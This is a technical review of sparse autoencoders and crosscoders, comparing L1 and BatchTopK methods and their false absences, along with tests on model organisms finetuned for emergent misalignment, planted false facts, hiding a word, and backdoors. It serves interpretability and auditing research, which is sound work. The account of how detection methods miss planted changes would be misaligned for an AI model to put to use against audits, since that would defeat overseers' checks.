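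Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is always known. They trained a linear probe on the activations to recognize each letter and then looked for the latent that best matched it. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the match for "starts with S" seemed good, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct). But it did not activate on "short", which the model could spell and the probe classified correctly.

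Another latent, for the word "short" itself, carried the information. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does when it fires. When Chanin and colleagues suppressed it, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they suppressed any other latent. This effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent and repeated the test. The model was therefore using the concept on a token where the main latent for that concept did not fire.

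The cause is the same incentive that merged "dog" and "labrador" in the earlier example. Every "short" token starts with S, so adding the S direction to the "short" latent lets training leave the general "starts with S" latent off for those tokens. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an L1 SAE with four latents for four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one concept, present in 5 percent of samples, occur only alongside another, present in 25 percent. The general concept's latent stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the samples that contained its concept. The SAE had a latent for each concept and the directions didn't overlap, so hierarchy alone produced the false zeros.

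To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues counted the tokens whose first letter a probe classified correctly but on which none of that letter's latents fired. A token counted only if suppressing one other latent, whose direction was somewhat similar to the probe's, had a much larger effect than suppressing any other. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. This rate probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the letter's latent fires too weakly. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

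*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and the L1 SAEs had the most absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had the least, because the general latents in their smaller sub-dictionaries can't rely on specialized latents to fill gaps. In a table from *AbsTopK* (2025) covering eight model and layer combinations, the absorption scores of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs never differed by more than 0.03. The scores (where 0 means no absorption) ranged from 0.23 to 0.53 for TopK and from 0.22 to 0.50 for JumpReLU, so the model and layer mattered much more than the choice between TopK and JumpReLU.

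Enlarging the dictionary therefore helps with rare concepts but can hide general ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse for every kind of SAE as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. To test their prediction that general concepts return in still larger dictionaries, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and looked for a latent that recognized the prefix "a". The table gives the recall of the best latent on four longer prefixes:

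| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Someone who had trained only the middle SAE might have concluded that the model had no general concept of the letter. But the SAEs also differed in L0, which was 32 for the two smaller ones and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues set the smaller SAEs' L0 to 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so the low L0 probably caused most of it. Karvonen and colleagues also saw less absorption at higher L0. The disagreement about size is still open because the two groups studied different kinds of models and Peng and colleagues have not tested their prediction on a language model's internal activations.

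In Chanin and colleagues' tests, SAEs with a higher L0 had latents with higher recall but lower precision. An auditor needs high recall to claim that a feature is absent, but researchers usually label a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, which give evidence of precision rather than recall. Anthropic's researchers could score how specific their latents were but found it harder to measure how reliably a latent fired when its concept was present.

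### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The disagreement between random seeds that Nelson and colleagues measured on Pythia-160M also appears in larger models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents across seeds. The same kind of disagreement appeared in three language models and several types of SAE. L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

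So a concept can lack a latent in one TopK run simply because of the seed. L1 training is more stable, but that doesn't make the dictionary more complete. If L1 runs tend to learn the same latents, they may also miss the same concepts, and a second run then provides less new evidence.

Common concepts seem to recur much more reliably. Peng and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, and that more prevalent features were more likely to persist. This can be consistent with Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, because a small dictionary contains mostly common concepts, while a large one also has a long tail of rare ones. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in synthetic data. With 10,000 latents, more frequently active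 features were much more reproducible across runs, but with 80 or 160 latents the relationship was weak.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in a new run. The stable latents, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting text. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. These results suggest that the average missing latent matters little, but they are less reassuring for an auditor, who may be looking for something rare.

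Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs but are divided up differently in each. Comparing latents one by one would then show a concept as missing from the second run even though both runs had covered it.

### Concepts that need several latents

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colors, and the points formed smooth, often curved shapes. The model also used these shapes. When they gradually moved an activation from the center of the "Wednesday" examples to the center of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

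Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. It can use a small, fixed group of latents that together span the whole shape, or it can "tile" the shape with latents that each cover one part. An SAE that tiled temperature might have latents for freezing weather and for fever but none for temperature. They found that SAEs in practice mix the two solutions, with many redundant latents of varying selectivity, which they call dilution. In their synthetic tests, the small, fixed group appeared only near a particular L0. Below it, unrelated groups of latents divided up the shape, and above it, many redundant latents fired for each point.

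Even when a small group of latents represents a concept, there may be no single latent in the group that is active whenever the concept is present. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle centered at zero. Latent activations can't be negative, so reaching every point on the circle takes at least three latents. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, the sparsest code for each point uses only the two nearest latents. Each latent is then off for a third of the circle, so none of the three would pass a test for "day of the week".

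*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when a single latent can isolate a concept. An L1-trained latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from everything else. Suppose a model represents temperature along a straight line. One latent can pick out "hot", but no single latent can pick out "mild", because there are other temperatures on both sides. Two latents can do it if one means "above 15 degrees" and the other "below 25 degrees", since both are active only for mild temperatures. No set of latents can pick out "extreme temperature" this way, because any latents that are all active at both ends of the line are also all active in the middle. On a circle, a flat boundary can cut off any arc, which is why tiling works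 there.

These results only establish which latents could exist, and training may not produce them. They also don't carry over directly to TopK, because it ranks latents against each other.

A researcher who finds no single latent for a concept can look for a group of latents that represent it together. Bhalla and colleagues fit a statistical model to data on which latents fire together and which rarely do. On synthetic data, this recovered the group of latents for each shape without labels. Similarity between latent directions alone was not enough to find the groups. The method is less reliable on real models because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but Bhalla and colleagues consider searches of this kind the best current option.

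### Searching for a concept you can already name

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody had specified than at acting on concepts chosen in advance. They review two large evaluations in which SAEs did poorly. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on Gemma 2 9B's activations. The other covered 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and finetuning were also better than SAEs at steering a model towards a chosen concept. Both evaluations started from a named concept, whereas SAEs have done well when the task is to find an unknown one, such as what makes people click on a headline.

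Information loss in the SAE explains the detection results. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. They usually contain less, because the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

A search for a missing concept begins with a concept that somebody has named, so by this distinction an SAE is a poor choice for the final check, even if it was an excellent way to come up with the concept. The first-letter task fits this view, since none of the Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested recognized first letters as well as a linear probe.

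The negative results may not be permanent. Peng, Movva and colleagues themselves point to newer work in which SAEs compete better on known concepts, especially when cost matters. Bhalla and colleagues attribute many of the failures to interpreting latents one at a time, which would mean that the information is in the dictionary but researchers are misreading it. If they are right, better ways of grouping latents would make negative searches more informative, except for concepts that the SAE fails to reconstruct at all.

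### Repeating the search

If one SAE has no latent for a concept, a researcher can train more. Suppose the model has the concept and each new run independently has the same chance of producing a latent for it. The chance that every run misses it is then:

| Chance that one run finds it | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% | Almost 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |
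| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Ten failures are strong evidence that a concept is absent from the model if the concept belongs in the middle row, but almost no evidence if it belongs in the bottom row. Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent isn't a safe guide to which row applies, because it describes latents that one run had already found, and those are disproportionately the ones that training finds easily. The chance could be much lower for a concept that an auditor picks in advance.

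A better estimate comes from searching for similar concepts that the model definitely has, as Anthropic did with the boroughs. Suppose a search finds 60 percent of comparable concepts and never reports one that isn't there. If we initially think the model is equally likely to have or lack the target concept, then after one failed search we should still put the chance that it has the concept at about 29 percent. The comparison concepts should be about as common and as general as the target.

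Changing the settings helps more than changing the seed, because each change addresses a particular cause of a missing latent. A larger dictionary, or more text about the subject, makes a rare concept more likely to get a latent. A smaller dictionary or a higher L0 can recover a general concept that has split into specific ones, although the synthetic tests showed that too high an L0 produces wrong directions. If the concept appears under any of these settings, the earlier failure to find it was an artifact of the settings used.

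But runs that share a method also share its weaknesses. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels and found absorption in all of them. Because the table assumes that runs are independent, it understates the chance that all ten miss a concept. Searching many dictionaries also makes a chance match more likely, so a researcher should run the same search on untrained SAEs of the same sizes before counting a match found after many attempts.

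## L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders compared on real model pairs

Most of what we know about false absences in real crosscoders comes from one paper, first released as *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025). Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and used activations from layer 13 of 26, on a mixture of web text and chats. The researchers set $k$ to 100 for BatchTopK and adjusted the L1 penalty to give about the same sparsity. On held-out data, L0 was 101 for L1 and 99.5 for BatchTopK.

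The decoder norms gave very different pictures of the same two models:

| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| No label | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Minder and colleagues ran Latent Scaling, their penalty-free refit, on 50 million tokens to find out which chat-only labels were wrong. They counted a label as false if the ratio was above 0.6, meaning the base model contains more than 60 percent as much of the latent as the chat model does. By this standard, 67.1 percent of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only labels were false (2,132 of 3,176), compared with 0.7 percent of BatchTopK's (1 of 134).

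The L1 figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Only 18 percent of the L1 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95 percent of shared latents. But the paper's stricter definition of a chat-specific latent requires an error ratio below 0.2, and its rankings of individual latents imply that only about 400 of the 3,176 qualify. Any figure from 18 to 87 percent is therefore defensible, depending on how much of a concept the base model may contain while the concept still counts as absent. The paper is also unclear about which ratio the 0.6 applies to, since it uses the symbol for the overall ratio but calls it the reconstruction ratio in the text.

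### Four more pairs

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama models and their chat versions, and on two pairs with narrower finetuning. One of these was Gemma 2 2B's chat model and Meditron3, a version finetuned on medical text. The other was a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason and a version that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Pair | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
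|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | No rate |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | No rate |

"Exclusive" here means exclusive to the finetuned model, so a false label is a false absence in the model it came from.

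The L1 crosscoders made far fewer false labels on the two narrow pairs than on the chat pairs, but a much larger share of their labels on the narrow pairs was false. On the reasoning pair, only one of 59 labels survived. This is the same base-rate effect seen in the synthetic tests. Narrow finetuning probably adds few new concepts, so few labels can be correct and the false ones make up a larger share.

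BatchTopK labelled no latents as specific to one model on the narrow pairs, so its false rate there is undefined. The paper reports it as 0.0 percent and includes it in the range it gives for the method, "0.0% to 13.4%". A crosscoder that labelled every latent as shared would get the same result on any pair of models, even one with thousands of real differences. With no model-specific labels to check, we can't rule out any error rate, whereas if BatchTopK had labelled 30 latents and all had passed, we could say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below about 10 percent.

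The Llama 3.2 1B result has a milder version of the same problem. If we treat the 17 latents as independent, 2 failures are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 36 percent. BatchTopK did much better than L1 on all three chat pairs, but only the Gemma result is strong evidence that its false rate is below 5 percent.

### What BatchTopK may have missed

The table of false labels also obscures a result in L1's favor. On Gemma, 1,044 of its chat-only latents weren't false by the 0.6 standard, compared with 133 for BatchTopK. If passing that test were enough to establish a real difference, L1 would have found nearly eight times as many real differences, but they would be mixed with twice as many false ones.

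Most of those L1 latents pass only because 0.6 is a lenient cut-off. Minder and colleagues also counted how many latents, including those not labelled exclusive, had ratios below each of several cut-offs.

| Pair | Below 0.2: L1 | Below 0.2: BatchTopK | Below 0.4: L1 | Below 0.4: BatchTopK | Below 0.6: L1 | Below 0.6: BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 13 | 301 | 201 | 979 | 982 | 2,035 |
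| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 234 | 382 | 765 | 1,263 | 1,594 | 2,073 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 24 | 137 | 236 | 517 | 790 | 1,109 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 7 | 13 | 21 | 55 | 35 | 158 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 22 |

BatchTopK has at least as many latents as L1 at each of these cut-offs, but the ratio varies a lot. At a cut-off of 0.2, BatchTopK has 23 times as many on Gemma and 1.6 times as many on Llama 3.1 8B.

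The same counts show that using decoder norms alone would miss many BatchTopK latents that Latent Scaling would flag. On Gemma, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2, but only 134 latents had the chat-only label, so at least 167 of the 301 lacked it. At least 285 low-ratio latents lacked the label on Llama 3.1 8B, and at least 120 did on Llama 3.2 1B. On the medical pair, all 13 low-ratio latents were unlabelled. Someone who looked only at decoder norms would have missed these 13 candidates and concluded that medical finetuning added nothing at that layer.

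Some of these latents may not be missed differences. To avoid the chat-only label, a latent needs a base direction more than a fifth as long as its chat direction. It can still get a low ratio if the two directions are far from parallel, because Latent Scaling measures only what lies along the chat direction. The latent might then represent a concept that finetuning rotated, or it might reconstruct something unrelated in the base model. The two directions differ more in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where only 61 percent of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between them, compared with 90 percent for L1. A researcher would have to look at the latents individually to tell these cases apart.

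For the reasoning pair, neither crosscoder had any latents below 0.2. This may be because reinforcement learning only changed how the model uses concepts it already had. But Latent Scaling can only score latents that exist, so the result would be the same if the crosscoders had failed to learn a latent for a new concept.

### Twins, interpretability and a second L1 crosscoder

The 109 pairs of twin latents described earlier are direct evidence that L1 training splits concepts. To measure how often twins fired in different contexts, Minder and colleagues took the tokens on which either twin exceeded 70 percent of the pair's maximum activation. A pair's score is the share of these tokens on which the other twin was below 30 percent of that maximum. It is 1 if one twin is always weak when the other is strong, and 0 if this never happens.

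These near-exact twins can't explain most of the false labels, because they involve at most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, or 3.4 percent. The other false labels must come from Complete Shrinkage, or from several base latents together reconstructing what one chat-only latent represents.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents were interpretable. Llama 3.3 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples that activated it. The interpretability score measured how well that explanation separated new activating examples from inactive ones on similar subjects, which is harder than separating them from random text. Minder and colleagues report that relatively few of the L1 chat-only latents were interpretable, while the BatchTopK ones were highly interpretable. The BatchTopK latents included ones for false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary and the length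 of answer the user wanted. Another responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to three other sensitive or offensive prompts.

Interpretability is only indirect evidence about whether a concept is absent from the base model, because a latent for a concept that both models share can also be easy to interpret. These scores do suggest that many L1 chat-only latents don't represent a clear concept. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the base model lacks "the concept".

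The paper describes five interesting latents from the L1 crosscoder. Four of them have low scaling ratios, and those four rank between 2,558th and 3,143rd out of 3,176 by norm difference. Their norm differences were between 0.90 and 0.95, so their base directions were short but not zero. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, by contrast, the three latents with the most extreme norms were all interpretable. Two responded to false or missing information in the user's message, and one responded to questions beyond the model's knowledge. Five hand-picked examples don't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to start an L1 audit with the latents whose base directions are closest to zero.

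There was also reason to suspect the frequently active latents. Among the L1 chat-only latents, activation frequency had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error ratio, so latents that fired more often tended to have more of their contribution missing from the base reconstruction. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation.

Minder and colleagues checked whether the L1 results came from a mistake in training this one crosscoder by applying Latent Scaling to the crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Kissane and colleagues had trained that crosscoder independently on the same models and layer, using 400 million activations, a different collection of web text and an L1 penalty that gave an L0 of 81. Minder and colleagues' rule classifies 265 of its 16,384 latents as chat-only and 98 as base-only.

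In Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, 17.7 percent of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents, close to the 18 percent in the larger crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher, which points to more Complete Shrinkage, though some chat-only latents were still clearly distinct from the shared ones. The similar results make a coding error or an odd choice of data an unlikely explanation for the L1 failures. Kissane and colleagues didn't train a BatchTopK crosscoder, so the results add no evidence about BatchTopK.

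### How fair is the comparison?

All the false rates above depend on Latent Scaling, which can miss a false label if the base model represents the concept in a very different direction or uses it in other contexts. The true rates could therefore be higher for both methods.

The two methods also don't face an equally hard test. The error ratio measures what the other latents leave unexplained in the base model, and BatchTopK training already fits the base direction to that same remainder by least squares. If training has reached the minimum, the ratio is simply

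$$\nu^\varepsilon = \frac{\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. A chat-only label already requires the first factor to be at most 0.2, so the error ratio can't exceed 0.2 and the latent passes automatically. In an L1 crosscoder, the penalty breaks this link, and a latent with a zero base direction can have a high error ratio.

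BatchTopK does avoid Complete Shrinkage, because it has no penalty. But the near-zero error ratios that Minder and colleagues report for it, and the correlation of 0.87 they found between those ratios and the norm difference, result partly from arithmetic. The independent evidence comes from the reconstruction ratio, which depends on what the other latents contribute. None of the 134 latents overlapped with the shared ones on that measure.

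The crosscoders also differed in how much variance they explained. At nearly the same L0, BatchTopK explained about 88 percent on Gemma and L1 about 84 percent, and the gap was about five percentage points on both Llama pairs. This is partly due to shrinkage, which lowers the variance an L1 crosscoder explains, but a dictionary that fits better might also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. The paper reports one crosscoder of each kind per pair, at one level of sparsity, so the false rate of 67.1 percent is for a single value of $\lambda$. A weaker penalty removes fewer base directions, but nobody has measured how the false rate changes with $\lambda$.

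Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents, and they also don't report how often the base-only label is false. This gap matters more for safety, because an auditor would need that rate to judge whether safety training really eliminated a dangerous concept. The number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 under L1 to 5 under BatchTopK, so most of the L1 base-only labels were probably false too.

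The chat format may also have made the base model appear to lack features it has. Most of the chat-only latents with low ratios fired mainly on template tokens, the special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A base model is unlikely to store a summary of the user's request at such a marker. It could still represent a harmful request on the words of the request, but a latent that fires mainly on markers would mostly miss this. Kissane and colleagues avoided the official template because it often broke the base model, which may be one reason they found fewer chat-only latents.

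The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the detailed results come from a single middle layer of a 2-billion-parameter model. The L1 failures appeared in every pair, so they probably aren't peculiar to Gemma. It is still unknown whether BatchTopK's low rate holds in much larger models, or in early and late layers. The same paper also reports patching experiments, which put parts of the chat model's activations into the base model's. These give some evidence that doesn't depend on Latent Scaling.

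### What later studies did

Anthropic's 2025 crosscoder update kept the L1 penalty "for simplicity of exposition", though Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wrote that TopK would be easy to use. They found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones on both sides fired in similar contexts, such as chatbot behavior. Latent Decoupling would explain this pattern.

They reproduced this symmetry with synthetic concepts that both models had but didn't always use on the same inputs. The crosscoder represented concepts that rarely occurred in both models at once as exclusive to one model, in equal numbers on each side. Because both models had these concepts, the exclusive labels were false absences if read as claims about what a model can represent. Reserving some latents for shared concepts, with a weaker penalty, made most of the exclusive latents interpretable,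 but their numbers stayed symmetric, so this didn't show that the labels were more accurate.

By 2026, BatchTopK had become a common choice. *Delta-Crosscoder* used it, as did Jiralerspong and Bricken, and both papers cited Minder and colleagues. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with L1 on a real pair of models.

BatchTopK prevents Complete Shrinkage only if the loss has no penalty on decoder lengths, and some studies may have partly reintroduced the problem by including one. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, using BatchTopK and an objective that weights L1 penalties differently for shared and exclusive latents. They appear to have kept those penalties in training. They didn't check their exclusive latents with Latent Scaling, so their finding that the dense model has more exclusive features rests on decoder norms alone. *Mechanistic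 Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* warns about spurious exclusive features, but its crosscoder also combines a TopK-style limit with a sparsity term in the loss, and it classifies latents by their decoder lengths and angles.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested BatchTopK's exclusive labels without using the crosscoder's own measurements. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model and the translated one to the second, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the resulting behaviors were. The sample was the 500 latents with the most extreme norms on each side of a standard BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, filtered for quality, and many of them wouldn't pass a strict cut-off on norms. Many got the lowest exclusivity score, meaning the translated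 direction produced essentially the same behavior in the other model. The result still shows that, even with BatchTopK, a ranking by decoder norms can't safely be read as a list of features the other model lacks.

The choice of method matters differently when researchers conclude that training added nothing. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used separate crosscoders to compare a base model with a version finetuned on examples and with a version trained by reinforcement learning. In both comparisons, most latents were shared, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards the ends of the scale, where latents are exclusive to one model. The two kinds of training differed strikingly at these ends. Because the decline was smooth, the number of "new" features depends on where one puts the cut-off.

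Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, concluded that on-policy distillation creates no new features. In this method, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders jointly on the original student, the distilled student and the teacher, and counted a model as dominating a latent if it accounted for more than half of the latent's total decoder length. In three experiments, the distilled student dominated no latents.

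This is the same kind of result as the zero on Minder and colleagues' reasoning pair, which started from the same small Qwen model. BatchTopK favors latents that help reconstruct several models, and two of the three models here were nearly identical, since the student's activations before and after training differed by only 7 to 12 percent of their length. A latent for a new concept in the trained student would have to compete with latents that help reconstruct all three models.

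Yu and colleagues also tested whether the student used each latent before and after training, which a crosscoder's shared activations can't show. For each version of the student, they put its activations into both student inputs and kept the teacher's fixed, then compared the results. On 3 million held-out tokens, no latent that fired at least ten times for one version was silent for the other, and more than 98 percent of the frequently used latents changed how often they fired by less than 20 percent. This is good evidence that the student kept using the concepts in the dictionary. It doesn't establish that distillation added no concepts, because the test can't detect a concept for which the crosscoder never learned a latent.

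## Tests on models given a known change

To count the differences a crosscoder misses, researchers need to know what the differences are. One way is to create a difference by finetuning a model to have a specific new behaviour. They then compare the finetuned model, called a model organism, with the original. A method that reports no difference between the two is wrong. Dumas and colleagues began building tests like this after working on ordinary chat models, where nobody knew the right answer and they found it hard to compare methods objectively.

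In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues tested crosscoders on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters:

- Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about how Kansas voted on abortion and one about baking cakes.
- One had learned to hide the word "gold" while giving hints about it.
- One had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers.
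- Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. The advice was about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and each subject had one Llama and one Qwen model.

### Why small changes get no latent

BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents makes small changes harder to learn. Suppose finetuning adds a vector of length 0.5 to the finetuned model alone. A latent for that vector ranks below any shared latent that contributes more than 0.25 to each model. When BatchTopK does not select the latent, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it has little chance to improve.

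If the change is also rare, leaving it out raises the dictionary's loss very little. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a small model with finetuned versions of it and found that the difference in activations was 0.6 to 5.3 percent of their variance. Kassem and colleagues trained crosscoders that explained 70 to 82 percent of the variance. A difference as small as Kumar's could go unnoticed in the unexplained part.

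Kassem and colleagues' method, also called Delta-Crosscoder, adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\left(x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \in R} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2 .$$

Here "ft" marks the finetuned model, and $R$ is the 80 percent of the dictionary outside the shared part. Ignoring biases, if the sum covered every latent, this term would be the squared length of the difference between the two models' reconstruction errors, so any error common to both would cancel. The sum leaves out the shared latents so that they can't absorb the difference. The term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made reconstruction worse.

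The latents in $R$ have their own places, half as many as the shared latents have, so a latent for a small change competes only with other latents in $R$.

The training data help too. Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the finetuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the texts. The finetuned model's answers are more likely to show the new behaviour, so the training data contain more of that behaviour even if the researcher doesn't know what it is. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the training data also included the organism's finetuning data when available, which an auditor might not have. Leaving out the finetuning data didn't weaken the results in the two settings tested.

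### What each crosscoder found

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three latents in $R$ with the most extreme decoder norms. They added and subtracted each latent's direction to see whether the behaviour changed as expected, and read the texts that most activated the latent. They counted a success when a latent passed these checks. The baselines were a "designated shared" crosscoder and two standard BatchTopK crosscoders.

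| Planted change | Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK, $k = 200$ | BatchTopK, $k = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

(The paper's summary gives four successes for BatchTopK with $k = 200$, but its text lists the five shown here. It also calls the failures "false positives", though they are misses.)

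All three baselines found the misaligned Qwen models and missed the misaligned Llama models, even though the harmful advice covered the same subjects. Whether a crosscoder detects a change therefore depends on the model as well as the behaviour. The ten results also aren't independent, since six of them come from two models. Even if they were, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26 percent.

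Good reconstruction did not indicate that a crosscoder had found the change. The $k = 400$ crosscoder explained the most variance, or tied for it, in all eight organisms for which the paper gives figures, yet it found the fewest changes. On the cake-baking organism, it explained 77.7 percent of the variance and missed the change, while Delta-Crosscoder explained 72.7 percent and found it.

Some misses might come from the ranking rather than the dictionary. If a baseline had a suitable latent that ranked fourth by decoder norm, a search of the top three would miss it. Whether a latent appears at all also depends on the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a dedicated feature crosscoder on Llama and Qwen with three seeds. All three runs had a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but only two had a Llama latent for American exceptionalism.

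Kassem and colleagues write that dedicated feature crosscoders also fail after narrow finetuning, but they report no results for them. In preliminary comparisons of base and finetuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken did have a problem with "mirror features", which are similar latents in the parts of the dictionary reserved for each model. Kassem and colleagues also don't remove the added loss, the separate allowance and the paired texts one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

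To check for false alarms, Delta-Crosscoder was run on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent in $R$ had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the other checks. This test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to find. A harder test would use a model finetuned on similar data without the planted behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained such controls for several planted backdoors and found that two apparent detections also appeared in the controls.

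### Working on the difference directly

If a researcher first subtracts what two models share, the shared content can't crowd out a difference between them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) does this without a dictionary. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, subtracts the base model's activations from the finetuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts and averages the differences at each position. It then translates the averages into words, and adds the averages to the finetuned model's activations to see what text the model generates.

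An AI agent received the results for 33 model organisms and could also send the models five prompts. It identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the lens by having a language model grade how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the finetuning. The two methods scored similarly on misalignment and false facts, and both got full marks for the hidden word, but the lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough because the lens's agent could question the models, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples and answers.

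A plain average can reveal changes that a standard crosscoder misses, perhaps partly because narrow finetuning shifts the activations even on unrelated text. A crosscoder with a separate bias for each model can absorb a constant shift into the biases instead of representing it with a latent.

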